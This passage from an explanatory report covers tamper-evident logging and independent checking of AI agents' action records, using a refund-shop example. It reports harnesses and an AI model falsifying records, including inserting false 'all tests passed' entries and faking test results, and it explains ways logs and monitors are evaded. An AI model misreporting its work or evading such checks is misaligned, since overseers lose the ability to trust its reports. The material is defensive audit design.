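| Agent-Warden, by Cui and colleagues | 0.2–3.5% on an artificial workload | Rebuilt the expected chain in all 120 runs | Network connections, memory-mapped files, labels after a restart |
| AgentSpy, by Bühler and colleagues | No significant difference in 12 comparisons | Flagged 14 of 18 attacks that the agent carried out | Its rules missed all four backdoors |
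| ExecWeave, by Wong and Chen | 62–409% on three artificial workloads | Found 18 of 30 programs that ran for about 16 milliseconds | Short-lived programs between checks |

The slowdowns are hard to compare because the workloads differ. A coding agent spends much of its time waiting for the model, which makes the slowdown from recording look small. Wong and Chen used programs that constantly wrote files and started other programs, and the longest took only about four seconds without the recorder. Bühler and colleagues ran each task ten times with recording and ten times without, which was enough to detect only a large slowdown. Bao and colleagues measured AgentSight on their own tasks and found a slowdown of 1.7–4.5%, close to the original result.

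Coverage depends partly on how a recorder collects events. The ExecWeave result in the table comes from a version that checks for running programs every 20 milliseconds. When ExecWeave checked every 500 milliseconds, it found none of the 30 short programs. AgentSpy records each system call as it happens. Its misses came from the backdoor script, which broke none of the rules because it changed a setting inside the folder where the agent was allowed to work. An investigator who already suspected the setting could still look for the change in a full record of system calls.

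According to *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a typical action by a coding agent produces tens of kilobytes of raw trace, mostly from routine steps such as loading libraries and checking files. The paper's software reduces this to lasting file changes, attempts to use the network, visible output and reads of secrets, and it counts the events it leaves out. An operator could put a summary like this in the outcome entry and store the raw trace separately.

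The refund agent needs such a recorder less because it has no shell. Its machine's system calls would show a connection to the gateway, but not whether the payment company paid customer D. The same limit applies to any MCP server on another machine. Operating-system records are much more useful for a coding agent with broad access to its own computer, as long as the agent can't switch off the recorder. Cui and colleagues assume that neither the agent nor an attacker controls the kernel, so an operator who relies on these records should run the agent without administrator rights.

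## Making later changes to the record show

Comparing the shop's log with the payment service's log helps a reader only if nobody has edited the entries in either log since they were written. Several people and programs could edit the agent record, and some have access to more of it than others.

Someone who breaks into the harness's machine usually wants to remove the newest entries, because those show the break-in. An administrator can log in legitimately and may want to change a single entry, perhaps to cover up a mistake. The operator controls the machines, the keys and the backups, so it can replace the entire log, and a dispute with a customer gives it a reason to do so. An agent with a shell on the machine that stores the log can also edit it. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) cites the investigators of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, who documented attempts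 to spoof, edit or delete transcripts.

File permissions can prevent some later changes to a log, but cryptography can only make changes visible to someone who checks. Schneier and Kelsey point out in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* that no cryptographic method can stop someone from deleting entries. Preventing deletion takes hardware that cannot overwrite data, or a paper printout.

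They also describe the simplest remedy, which is to send each entry straight to a trusted machine that the attacker cannot reach. This requires a fast and reliable connection. The shop could do this today, and it would stop an intruder or the agent from changing entries already sent. A customer would still have to trust the shop, which owns both machines.

### The hash chain

In a hash chain, each entry's hash depends on every entry before it. If H is the hash function, the logger computes

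```
hash(n) = H( hash(n−1), entry(n) )
```

and stores the result with the entry. The first entry uses an agreed starting value in place of a previous hash.

A toy version, simple enough to work through by hand, multiplies the previous fingerprint by 37, adds the refund amount in euros and keeps the last three digits as the new fingerprint. The chain below starts from 123 and covers the shop's calls 2, 6 and 7.

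| Call | Amount requested | Stored fingerprint | Fingerprint after someone changes 260 to 160 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 591 | 591 |
| 6 | 260 | 127 | 027 |
| 7 | 180 | 879 | 179 |

Suppose an administrator changes 260 to 160 and nothing else. A reader who repeats the calculation gets 027 where the log has 127, so verification fails at call 6. If the administrator also replaces 127 with 027, verification fails at call 7, where the reader gets 179 and the log has 879. The administrator can then replace 879 with 179, and the chain verifies. But it now ends in 179, so anyone who wrote down 879 beforehand can tell that the log has changed.

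The toy function would be useless in practice because refunds of 260 and 1,260 euros give the same fingerprint. Real logs use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows how to find two texts with the same hash. Log entries, like the configuration manifest, need a fixed format before hashing. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) uses a binary format.

### Cutting off the end, or rewriting everything

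Deleting the last entries doesn't break a chain. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a biosecurity screening system for AI agents, points out that the beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain. In the shop's session, someone could delete entries 21 and 22, the only entries about call 12, and the remaining twenty would still verify.

*CATP* (2026) describes a system for authorising and logging agents' actions. In one test, the researchers cut a log of 600 entries to 550 and then to 350 in a separate case, and both shortened logs passed the local check. Bindschaedler and colleagues edited or deleted single events at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events. The hash chain exposed the change at nine positions but missed it at the last event. They report this as 90% detection, but the figure depends on which positions they chose. Random damage would almost never hit the last event,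 but an intruder has good reason to target it first.

Anyone who can write to the whole file can change an early entry and recompute every hash after it, as the administrator did in the toy example. An ordinary computer could do this for a year of the shop's entries within minutes. Help Net Security's *Halo-record*, an article about an open-source logger for agents, describes an operator who deletes the entries from an embarrassing Tuesday and recomputes the chain.

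The operator can also keep two versions of the log and show them to different readers. Both chains pass verification, so the readers can discover the difference only by comparing their copies.

### Signatures and keys that the logger destroys

A digital signature is made with a private key and checked with a public key. If the logger signs the latest hash, the signature covers the entire chain up to that point. An administrator without the private key can recompute the hashes but can't sign the new final hash. The operator owns the key, so it can sign any version of the log.

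Some systems instead use a keyed hash, which is faster but requires the same secret key to make and check a tag. Kodathala acknowledges that aiAuthZ, the gateway that ties tool calls to signed human messages, holds each user's key and so could produce a valid tag itself. The operator can use the tags to check that a message is authentic, but an outside adjudicator would have to trust the operator.

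Either kind of key is at risk if it stays on the logging machine, because an intruder can copy it and use it to forge old entries. Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee proposed a remedy in 1997. Ma and Tsudik (2008), in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, credit them as the first to define the goal for audit logs, which is that an attacker who obtains the current key must not be able to alter entries from before the break-in. Schneier and Kelsey combined changing keys with a hash chain in a scheme that they published in full in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999). It works as follows:

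1. The logging machine shares a secret starting key with a trusted machine elsewhere.
2. For each entry, it encrypts the content, adds the encrypted content to the hash chain, and uses the current key to compute a tag on the chain's latest hash.
3. It hashes the current key to get the next one, then destroys the current key.

Since nobody can run a hash function backwards, an intruder who breaks in at entry 500 can compute the keys for later entries but not the key for entry 499. The trusted machine still has the starting key, so it can recompute every key and check all the tags. If someone broke into the shop's harness at 14:30, they could not change the 14:20 entry for call 12 without invalidating a tag, but they could write anything from 14:30 onwards. Schneier and Kelsey warn that a careful attacker might even log a fake break-in hours after the real one.

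Ma and Tsudik found two further weaknesses. One is that an intruder can still delete the end of the log if those entries have not yet reached the trusted machine. The intruder can't add entries to the shortened log, because the key needed to do so no longer exists, so the log will look as if the agent stopped acting. If the system wrote an entry every minute, even when nothing happened, a gap would be suspicious. Ma and Tsudik object that logging at a fixed rate wastes resources, which matters for the medical implants they discuss but much less for a shop.

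The other weakness affects a reader who asks the trusted machine to check only the final tag. An intruder can change old entries, recompute the hashes up to the present and tag the new ending with the current key. The tags on the altered entries no longer match, but the reader will notice only if the trusted machine checks each one. Ma and Tsudik's own scheme merges all the tags into a single running signature, and an attacker can't remove a part of it. In the scheme's simplest form, the reader has to process the whole log to verify one entry.

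Operators can use existing software for this. The *secure-logging* module of syslog-ng, an established open-source logging program, encrypts each entry with its own key and immediately discards the key. But an operator that also runs the trusted machine has the starting key and can recreate the entire log, so these schemes protect the operator against intruders and do little for its customers.

### Hash trees

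To check one entry against the end of a hash chain, a reader needs every entry in between. A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, avoids this by hashing entries in pairs. For four entries:

```
A = H(entry 1)    B = H(entry 2)    C = H(entry 3)    D = H(entry 4)
left = H(A, B)    right = H(C, D)
root = H(left, right)
```

To prove that entry 3 is in the tree, the logger gives the reader entry 3, D and "left". The reader hashes the entry to get C, combines C with D to get "right", and combines "left" with "right" to get the root. If the result matches the root the reader already has, entry 3 is in the log and nobody has changed it. The reader learns nothing about the other customers' entries beyond two hashes.

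A proof for a log of four entries needs two hashes, and each doubling of the log adds one more. A million is slightly less than 2 to the power of 20, so a proof for a log of that size needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, built a version for 80 million events in which a proof took about 3 kilobytes. They estimated that a proof from a hash chain might take 800 megabytes. Their prototype logged 1,750 events a second on one processor core, so it could log a thousand sessions like the shop's in about 13 seconds.

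Their tree also lets a reader who has yesterday's root ask the logger to prove that today's log begins with exactly the same entries as yesterday's. The proof again needs only a few hashes, and an operator who has rewritten any of yesterday's entries can't produce it.

Each branch can also carry a summary of the entries beneath it, such as the largest refund. An auditor who asks for all refunds above 100 euros then receives those entries along with proof that the logger skipped none, because every omitted branch has a maximum of 100 euros or less. This would help with the shop's claim about approvals, although it covers only refunds that somebody logged.

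Crosby and Wallach insist that these proofs are worthless unless someone asks for them. An operator that knows nobody will ever check a particular root can change the entries under it without risk. An operator can also rebuild the whole tree as easily as a chain, so the reader needs a root that the operator handed over before the dispute.

### Timestamps and write-once storage

A timestamp authority receives a hash, adds the current time and signs both. The usual format is RFC 3161, an internet standard from 2001. The authority never sees the log, and its signature shows that the hashed data existed by that time. If the shop altered entry 22 the next day, it could get a timestamp for the new version, but that timestamp would show the later date.

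A timestamp shows the latest time an entry could have been written. An entry for call 12 with a 15:00 timestamp existed by 15:00, but the harness could have written it at 14:20 or 14:59. The authority signs whatever it receives and has no duty to publish a list of what it has signed, so an operator could obtain timestamps for two versions of the log in the same hour and later show whichever version suits it.

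EU law presumes that data with a "qualified" timestamp from a supervised provider are intact. A party that disputes a log with such a timestamp therefore has to show that the log was changed. *Mandato* (2026), a design for enforcing signed instructions on agents, uses ordinary RFC 3161 timestamps at first and aims to replace them with qualified ones.

Write-once storage prevents changes instead of revealing them. In the 1980s, the astronomer Cliff Stoll connected a printer to a computer on his network so that an intruder could not erase the log. Today a cloud storage service can refuse to overwrite or delete a file until a set date. Some services let a privileged administrator lift the lock, so the shop should check which setting it has. Even a strict lock protects only the file in that location, so the operator could write a different log elsewhere and present it to a reader who doesn't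 know where the original is. A lock also makes it harder for the shop to delete personal data when a customer asks.

### Anchors and the exposed window

An anchor closes most of these gaps by storing the latest hash where the operator can't change it. The anchor should also include the number of entries. In the *CATP* test, the researchers saved anchors at entries 200 and 400. The log with 350 entries conflicts with the second anchor, so a reader can tell that at least 50 entries are missing. The log with 550 entries agrees with both anchors, so a reader can't detect the deletion.

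Each anchor in *CATP* takes only 191 or 192 bytes, and an accountant or the shop's payment company could store them without seeing any customer's data. Schneier and Kelsey suggest that two machines exchange their latest hashes and write them into each other's logs. If the shop and the payment company did this, neither could rewrite its own log without contradicting the other's. Crosby and Wallach mention publishing the hash in a newspaper.

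Entries remain exposed to undetected changes until the next anchor. The table assumes that the shop runs a thousand sessions a day like the earlier one, producing 22,000 entries spread evenly over ten hours. It also assumes that the shop anchors the log at the start of every hour or every minute, 24 hours a day.

| | Hourly anchors | Anchors every minute |
|---|---|---|
| Longest exposure of an entry | 60 minutes | 60 seconds |
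| Average exposure | 30 minutes | 30 seconds |
| Exposure of entry 22, written at 14:20:35 | 39 minutes 25 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Entries exposed just before an anchor | About 2,200 | About 37 |
| Anchors per day | 24 | 1,440 |

Hourly anchors would give an employee who saw the timeout at 14:20 time to edit the entry after the customer phoned. Anchoring every minute would leave enough time only for a program already in place.

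Anchors may also come later than the interval in the shop's settings. *CATP* notes that an outage lengthens the exposed part of the log, and Bindschaedler and colleagues warn that an operator may delay an anchor on purpose. Whoever holds the anchors should therefore raise an alarm when one is late. Brömme suggests immediately anchoring important events, such as approvals and external tool calls, and anchoring routine messages in periodic batches. The shop could anchor each approval above 100 euros before releasing the money.

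A reader should get the anchor directly from whoever holds it, because an operator that rewrites its log can also supply an anchor that matches the new version. For the same reason, a witness run by the operator proves nothing to a customer, as Help Net Security notes.

### Three designs for agents

Three designs from 2026 combine these techniques for agents. Kodathala's aiAuthZ gateway, published in July, keeps the log on a separate machine that the agent has no password or key for. Each row's hash covers the previous hash, the sequence number and the contents of the main fields. The gateway's verification tool reports the first break in the chain and whether it comes from a missing sequence number, a wrong previous hash or an altered row.

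In the main tests, which covered 15 models and eight attack scenarios, the gateway blocked every dangerous call that reached it and added at most 0.03 milliseconds. The log was checked with automated software tests, including tests of edits, deletions and erasures. All of them passed, which shows that the code follows its design. The gateway makes its latest hash available for anchoring but leaves the anchoring to the operator. Kodathala states that without anchoring, someone with privileged access could rewrite the whole log and nobody could detect it.

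The gateway also gives the user a QR code as a receipt, which stays readable after someone forwards or photographs it. In tests of eight kinds of handling, with 25 trials each, 94% of the receipts verified, and none of 25 forgeries made with a wrong key passed. But checking a receipt requires the gateway's secret key, so a customer would need the operator's help.

The Agent Flight Recorder, from September, adds each event to a hash chain and builds a hash tree from every 100 events. It combines each tree's root with the previous combined hash and writes the result to a public blockchain, a shared database that many independent computers extend and no single party can rewrite. Recording an event took a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log.

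When the recorder used trees as well as the chain, it caught every edit and deletion, including those at the last event. This presumably depends on the attacker leaving the stored tree alone. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that after a break-in, detecting that the end of the log was cut off requires a copy on another machine. Only the version with blockchain anchors caught forks, in which an operator keeps two histories, and it caught all ten. The events came from a simulated agent, except for 38 in the speed test, which came from real programming tasks.

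Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the computing work on a test network and estimated the costs for Ethereum, a large public blockchain, and for a cheaper network built on top of it. The costs below are for 100,000 events at one event per second.

| Events per anchor | Exposed window | Cheaper network | Ethereum itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $22.95 | $68,850 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $2.30 | $6,885 |
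| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $0.23 | $689 |

At these prices, one anchor costs about a quarter of a cent on the cheaper network. Anchoring every minute would cost the shop around $3.30 a day there and $9,900 a day on Ethereum itself. These estimates assume constant fees, but actual fees rise and fall.

Brömme's paper, also from September, describes an architecture but includes no implementation or measurements. A component outside the agent's reach captures selected events, converts them to a standard format, hashes them and anchors the hashes on a blockchain. The paper is most useful for explaining what such an anchor can't prove. If several agents submit hashes at once, network delays and fees may change their order of arrival, so the logger has to number the events itself. A compromised logger could also replace a real message with a harmless one and anchor that. The chain would still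 verify, as it did when Dai and colleagues had a harness falsify records.

### Blockchain, timestamp service or transparency log

A transparency log is a public hash tree that one organisation runs and outsiders monitor. The best-known use is Certificate Transparency, which publishes the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. *Right to History* (2026) applies the idea to agents' actions and reports that Certificate Transparency now protects billions of certificates.

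| | Timestamp authority | Transparency log | Public blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reader relies on | The authority's key and clock | The log's operator and its monitors | The network continuing to run |
| Two versions of one log | Can stay hidden | Visible to anyone who watches the operator's submissions | Visible if both come from the same account |
| Parties must agree on | Which authority to accept | Which log to accept | Which account belongs to the operator |
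| Cost per anchor | Low | Low | A fee that varies |

Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that a blockchain is the only option that requires no prior agreement, which would help two companies that share no trusted institution and whose agents have harmed each other. But their system needs the operator to announce in advance which blockchain account and program it will use. Otherwise the operator could anchor a second history from another account and later claim it was the real log. Using a well-known timestamp authority may require no more agreement than this, especially in the EU, where the law already specifies how courts should treat qualified timestamps.

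They also concede that a transparency log or timestamp authority may be cheaper and simpler when the parties already have an agreed auditor, but they did not test how either compares with the blockchain. *NovaFabric*, the recorder for agent runs, combines an RFC 3161 timestamp with a hash tree and needs no blockchain.

The organisation that runs a transparency log could rewrite it without anyone noticing. *Notarized Agents* (2026), which proposes receipts from the services that agents use, guards against this by having independent witnesses sign the log's root. The organisation can still refuse to return an entry. Anchoring the log in a blockchain doesn't solve that problem either, because the blockchain stores only hashes and the operator has to supply the log itself. If the operator loses the log, the anchor shows that a log existed but not what was in it.

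The refund shop has an auditor and sells to customers in one legal system, so an hourly timestamp, with a copy of the hash and entry count sent to the auditor, would probably serve it better than a blockchain. The shop could shorten the interval if disputes became common.

### Erasing personal data while the chain still verifies

A customer in the EU may have the right to have their personal data erased. Deleting an email in the hash chain would break verification at that entry, which is another reason to keep long texts in a separate store.

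Schneier and Kelsey's scheme avoids the problem even for text inside the log, because its chain covers the encrypted content. If the shop destroys the key, nobody can read the text, but the chain still verifies as long as the shop keeps the encrypted data. In Kodathala's gateway, the chain covers a hash of the content, so the operator can delete the encrypted data too. The gateway keeps the row and logs the erasure as a new event, so a reader can tell the erasure from tampering.

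*Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026) recommends a separate encryption key for each person. To erase customer D's data, the shop would destroy that customer's key and every backup of it. The keys should be random and independent, so that nobody can generate a destroyed key again from another one. The Agent Flight Recorder instead derives a key for each batch of events from a master secret, and a key for each event from the batch key. This lets the operator give an auditor the keys to only three events out of a thousand, but it complicates erasure, because anyone with the batch key or the master secret can generate a deleted event key again.

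A hash of the original text may remain after the key is destroyed, and both the gateway and the Flight Recorder keep one. Someone can use the hash to guess short personal details, as with the refund amounts discussed earlier. An ordinary computer can hash all billion possible nine-digit phone numbers in minutes, and someone with a leaked list of email addresses can hash each one and look for a match. Anyone who has a copy of a longer text can hash it to confirm that it was once in the log.

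The shop can avoid this by putting the hash of the encrypted text into the chain. Once the key is destroyed, someone who guesses the original text can't confirm the guess, because they can't encrypt it the same way. Alternatively, the shop can add a long random value to the text before hashing and destroy that value together with the key. It also has to check the fields it left readable, because the time, order number and amount may still identify customer D to anyone who can look up the order.

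After the erasure, an auditor can confirm that the entry existed and that nobody has altered it, but can no longer read what the customer wrote. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that whether destroying a key counts as erasure under EU law depends on the jurisdiction, on how long the operator keeps the rest of the record, and on whether the remaining fields can be linked to a person.

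## Checking the agent's record against one it did not write

A hash chain preserves whatever the harness wrote, so a log that passes verification may still list a refund that never happened or omit one that did.

Dai and colleagues tested this with aider, a harness for programming work. They added a hash chain to its record and made it falsify that record as it ran. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model. In another 14 it added a paragraph the model had never written, stating that all the tests had passed. The chain verified on all 28 records, as expected from Zhao's proof about integrity and coverage.

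None of the sixteen agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues audited kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the program that produced it. Thirteen kept no log designed for outside checking, and three kept an append-only log that the framework itself wrote. An AI model judged the frameworks by reading their source code and had to quote a file and line for each verdict. A model from another vendor also found no independently checkable record in any of them. The two models disagreed only about aider, which the second gave partial credit, and human judges sided with the first in a blind recheck. The audit excluded harnesses without public source code, such as Claude Code.

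### What a careful reader notices

The same study measured how well readers detect a false record. Five programming harnesses worked on fourteen tasks, eight modelled on real production failures and six taken from a standard set of software bugs. Each harness attempted each task twice with Claude Sonnet 5 and twice with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Three also ran with GPT-5.5. No run lasted longer than seven minutes.

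The researchers copied 115 records from the Sonnet 5 runs and altered each copy in one place by removing an entry, adding one or changing one (for example, turning a failed test into a passed one). They refined the alterations until an AI model that saw both versions side by side could no longer reliably pick the altered one. Each reader then judged one version of a record without seeing the other.

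| Reader | Altered records called altered | Unaltered records called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Majority of three people | 37% | 10% |

Altered records are probably rare, which makes Gemini's 85% detection rate less impressive. If 50 records out of 1,000 were altered, Gemini would flag about 43 of them, along with about 400 unaltered ones. Sonnet 5 would flag 24 altered records and about 50 unaltered ones. Most of the alarms from either model would be false.

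The human readers were volunteers the researchers knew, so a trained investigator might do better. A reader can miss a false entry in a run's record and still learn from the record what went wrong. Sonnet 5 named the software fault in 91% of runs when it had the record, compared with 17% when it had only the final code.

### A record written outside the harness

A harness has to call a model and act on its surroundings, so Dai and colleagues recorded both the calls and the actions. A proxy logged every request to the model and every reply. The sandbox, the closed environment where the agent ran, logged every program that started and every file that changed. These logs formed an independent record in a database outside the harness's control. In the GPT-5.5 runs, the harness could reach the network only through the proxy. Another small program copied the agent record while the harness was writing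 it, so if the record was edited later, it would no longer match the copy.

After a run, software splits the agent record into units. A unit is one piece of text from the model, the arguments of one tool call, or one tool result. The software then compares the two records in both directions:

- It looks for each unit of the independent record in the agent record. If a unit is missing there, the harness omitted it.
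- It looks for each unit of the agent record in the independent record. If a unit is missing there, the harness invented or changed it.

Both searches are necessary. In the 28 falsified aider records, searching the agent record exposed only the 14 missing replies, and searching the independent record exposed only the 14 added paragraphs.

Each record format needs its own splitting rule, which took 15 to 26 lines of code. Some formats also need exemptions, because a harness may legitimately write text that never passed through the proxy. The exemptions depend on the text's position in the record, never its wording. Otherwise, anyone who knew an exempt phrase could hide a false entry by including that phrase.

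### Results on unseen records

An auditor typically receives one record and has no original to compare it with. The GPT-5.5 runs came closest to this situation because the researchers fixed every rule and exemption before the first run.

| Records | Alterations found | Unaltered records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 runs, with the originals available | 98 of 115 | Not measurable |
| DeepSeek runs, one record at a time | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115 with the exemptions named beforehand, 1 with later ones added |
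| GPT-5.5 runs on three harnesses | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| GPT-5.5 runs on the other two harnesses, added later | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

A run often ends before the harness sends the last tool result back to the model, so that result appears in the agent record but not in the proxy's log. This caused most of the 37 false alarms on the DeepSeek runs. The researchers had an exemption for this case in one format and later extended it to two others. An auditor who applies the method to an unfamiliar harness should expect to make similar adjustments, and should test the adjusted rules on new records.

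The result of 0 out of 84 could have meant that the rules were too loose to catch anything. To check, the researchers compared 199 unaltered records with the independent record of a different task, and the software flagged all 199.

A difference between the two records doesn't always mean dishonesty, so someone has to examine it before accusing anyone. On 15 of the 84 unaltered records, the software found tool calls that SWE-agent had dropped, the fault described earlier. On 6 of 28 unaltered records from another harness, cline, it found long files that cline had stored in shortened form. The 52 of 56 in the last row depends on a correction. The scoring script, finalized beforehand, could not read one harness's database export properly and found only 3 of the 8 omissions in that harness's records. With the export decoded, the same check found all 8.

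The independent record, including a copy of the agent record, needs about 1.08 times the storage of the agent record alone. The researchers' system used 2.78 times as much, because two harnesses rewrote their whole file at every step and the system kept each version. The proxy added a median of about 1.2 milliseconds per call, which is negligible compared with the seconds a model may take to reply.

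### What the comparison misses

This check can miss a change to the last tool result. If that result never goes back to the model, the proxy cannot log it, and the sandbox records only the exit code, a number that shows whether a program reported success or failure. One of the two alterations missed in the main GPT-5.5 test was of this kind. Likewise, if the shop's session had ended at call 12, before the harness sent the model anything about the timeout, a log of model traffic could not have confirmed the timeout entry.

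Copying genuine text also got false entries past the check at first. Dai and colleagues gave an AI model the rules, the exemptions and the independent record, and asked it to add a false entry to each of 100 records. The check caught all 65 attempts that used new wording. The other 35 copied genuine model output, and all of them passed because the check only tested whether the text appeared somewhere in the independent record. In a stricter version, each unit of the independent record can normally match only one entry. This version caught every attempt in a second round of 50, but it also flagged 2 of 21 unaltered cline records. The stricter rule is right for payments, because one payout should never confirm two refunds.

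A harness can also give the model false results. In 14 runs, the researchers installed a program that replaced a failed test's output with a passing result before it reached the model or the agent record. The false result therefore appeared in both the model traffic and the agent record, so the two agreed. The replacement took effect in 11 runs, and the sandbox's exit codes exposed it in all 11, with no false alarms in 14 normal runs. Similarly, if the shop's harness reported a failed refund to its model as successful, the model traffic would also show a successful refund, and only the payment service's records would show that it had failed.

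The operator in this study ran the sandbox and the database, so a dishonest operator could rewrite the independent record to match the agent record. As a further check, the researchers retrieved the model provider's own stored copies of all 708 model calls from the main GPT-5.5 test. Every copy matched the proxy's log exactly. For the two harnesses added later, which received the model's replies as a stream, the provider returned copies of only 72% and 74% of calls.

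All the tasks were short programming jobs. Agents that run for days, summarise their own history or hand work to other agents may produce many more harmless differences, and nobody has measured how many.

### Reconciling the shop's refunds

Reconciliation means comparing two records of the same actions in both directions. It requires much less software for the refund agent than for a programming agent. The agent's record contains two successful refunds and one whose effect is unknown, while the payment service lists three payouts. The harness sent an idempotency key with every request, so a reader can match refunds to payouts by key instead of guessing from amounts and times.

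| Payment service | Agent record | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 40 euros, key r-4471-02 | Call 2, succeeded | Match |
| 75 euros, key r-4471-10 | Call 10, succeeded | Match |
| 60 euros, key r-4471-12 | Call 12, effect unknown | The money went out, so the shop adds the outcome |
| No payout | Call 6, 260 euros refused by policy | As expected |
| No payout | Call 7, 180 euros declined by a person | As expected |

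The reader takes each payout on the payment service's list and looks for it in the agent's record. Auditors work in this direction, from an outside source into the books, to test whether the books are complete. Here the check shows that call 12, which the harness logged without a completion, did pay out 60 euros. If the harness had logged only completed calls, that payout would have had no matching entry, and the reader would have found an omission.

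The reader looks for each refund in the agent record among the payment service's records. Both refunds marked as successful are there. If the agent record had also listed a successful refund of 50 euros with no matching payout, the harness might have invented the entry, the payment might have failed after the service accepted it, or it might have gone through another payment company. The reader should also confirm that the refused refunds have no payouts. A payout of 180 euros on order B would suggest that the agent had bypassed the approver or that an employee had paid by hand.

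Comparing totals is a poor substitute because errors can cancel out. The agent's record totals 115 euros and the other record 175, and the difference of 60 happens to point to call 12. But if the agent's record had also contained an invented refund of 60 euros, both totals would be 175.

The entries also need enough detail to compare. If the payment service's list contained only references and the word "refund", all three payouts would match even if the agent had paid 600 euros instead of 60.

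The reconciliation leaves several questions open. The harness's entries for calls 4, 6 and 7 still need to be checked against another source, such as the approval tool for call 7 or a log of model traffic for all three. If the agent can also issue vouchers, the shop needs a separate list of them to check against. Payment records can't show whether customer D's lamp was damaged.

The shop could reconcile each day's refunds the following afternoon. A refund requested just before midnight may appear in the next day's payouts, so the first comparison should mark it as pending. If it is still unmatched after two days, somebody should investigate. The shop should save each day's result, even when there are no differences, because an auditor may later want to know whether anyone was checking.

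### Choosing who writes the independent record

No single writer covers everything the shop's agent does.

| Writer | What it can confirm | What it misses | Main cost | Added personal data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy in front of the model | Every tool call the model requests, including those refused later | Whether the action took effect | Storage for long texts | A second copy of everything the model reads |
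| Gateway in front of the tools | Calls that reach the tools, with their arguments | Calls refused earlier, and tools the agent reaches another way | Another service to run | Arguments, and results if logged |
| Sandbox | Programs, files and exit codes | Effects on other companies' systems | Slower programs, sometimes a lot | File names and commands |
| Model provider's copy | The same traffic as the proxy | Calls that the provider did not store | Dependence on the provider's terms | Little, if the provider already stores the text |
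| Service the agent acts on | Payments, deliveries and other effects | Refused calls, and the reason for an action | Often only the work of matching | Usually none |

For the refund agent, the payment service is the obvious source of an independent record because it already keeps a list of refunds, runs outside the shop, and has its own reasons to get the amounts right. A log of model traffic would add the refused calls, but it would also copy every complaint and photograph the model received. No comparable service handles most of a programming agent's actions, so a sandbox and a proxy are more useful there.

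Vispute and Kadam (2026), in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, describe such a check for an agent that diagnoses faults in Oracle's cloud systems. Separate components log the agent's MCP messages, shell commands and file changes in a folder that the agent can read but not write to. After each session, a script checks the agent's own report against these logs, and the logs against the report. In their example, the agent reported a search in the Montreal region, but the request it sent named Ashburn. Comparing only which tools the agent used would have missed this.

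The script reduces its findings to a "fidelity score" between 0 and 1, but measured results have not yet been published. An average like this is useful for spotting unreliable agents, but an auditor should still see every mismatch, because one hidden payment among a hundred accurate entries might barely lower the score.

If no independent record exists, an investigator can at least compare different files from the same harness. The open-source agent OpenClaw writes both log files and a session transcript. According to *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), tool calls that appear in the logs but not in the transcript can suggest that someone tampered with the transcript. Comparing the files may expose an edit to one of them, but not a false entry that the harness wrote to both.

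**Copies held by the provider.** A company that buys an agent as a finished product may be unable to install a proxy. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* announces transcripts of sessions with two of its agents, including prompts, responses and tool activity. The transcripts are stored on Anthropic's servers, so a customer's employee could not easily rewrite them. But Anthropic makes both the model and the harness, so a customer who wants to check that software would be relying on Anthropic's own record.

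Audit tools also have to cover the product in use. Claude for Operators' *Audit & Compliance*, a guide last verified in February 2026, said that Anthropic's audit tools did not capture sessions with Cowork, its agent for office work. The beta version announced later covers Cowork, but not Claude Code on the web or sessions that run through the cloud services of Amazon, Google or Microsoft. According to Anthropic's *Compliance API 常见问题*, a Chinese-language FAQ, the separate feed of user activity contains nothing from before the customer switched it on. A customer should therefore check which products are covered before an incident.

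*Notarized Agents* proposes that the service receiving an agent's request sign a receipt, encrypt it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publish it in a transparency log. A compromised agent cannot forge a receipt because it doesn't have the service's key. The receipt contains hashes of the request and the result instead of their text. Creating one took a median of 0.45 milliseconds, and each was under half a kilobyte.

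In May 2026 no services issued these receipts, and they have little reason to start. A service that conspires with the operator could sign a false receipt, and an action that reaches no participating service produces none. Whoever runs the log can also withhold receipts, so the paper suggests having that party sign a statement that the list is complete, downloading the whole log, or publishing to several logs. The shop can get part of this benefit today by asking the payment company for a signed monthly statement of the number and total amount of all payouts from the agent's account.

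**Privacy.** An independent record may create a second copy of a customer's message, which the shop would also have to protect and erase on request. Zhao recommends keeping only the fields that the decision rule needs and limiting access and storage time. For refunds, these fields might be the key, amount, payee, time and status. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) suggests showing each kind of reader only what they need, so that customer D could see the entries about order D but not anyone else's.

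Some commercial audit logs already leave out the text of conversations. According to Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365*, Microsoft deliberately limits its main audit log to data about Copilot interactions and excludes the prompts. Anthropic's *Access audit logs* describes an export that contains identifiers for chats but not their titles or content. These logs can help show that an interaction took place, but an auditor needs a separate export to see what the user asked.

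The shop could store hashes of long texts in the independent record instead of the texts. Both writers would then have to prepare the text in exactly the same way, as with the parts of the configuration manifest. The software of Dai and colleagues could tolerate differences in spacing only because it had both texts. Hashes would also show that two entries differ, but not how.

When the shop reports the result, it should say who wrote the record it used for comparison. *When Agents Act Unwatched* argues that the label "verified" is not enough on its own, and that a report should name the validator, the source of the evidence, how separate the validator is from the agent, and the rule for ending the check. The shop might write that its accounts department compared all refunds in the agent record for 3 November with the payment company's list of payouts from the agent's account, and resolved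 every difference.

### When the independent record has gaps

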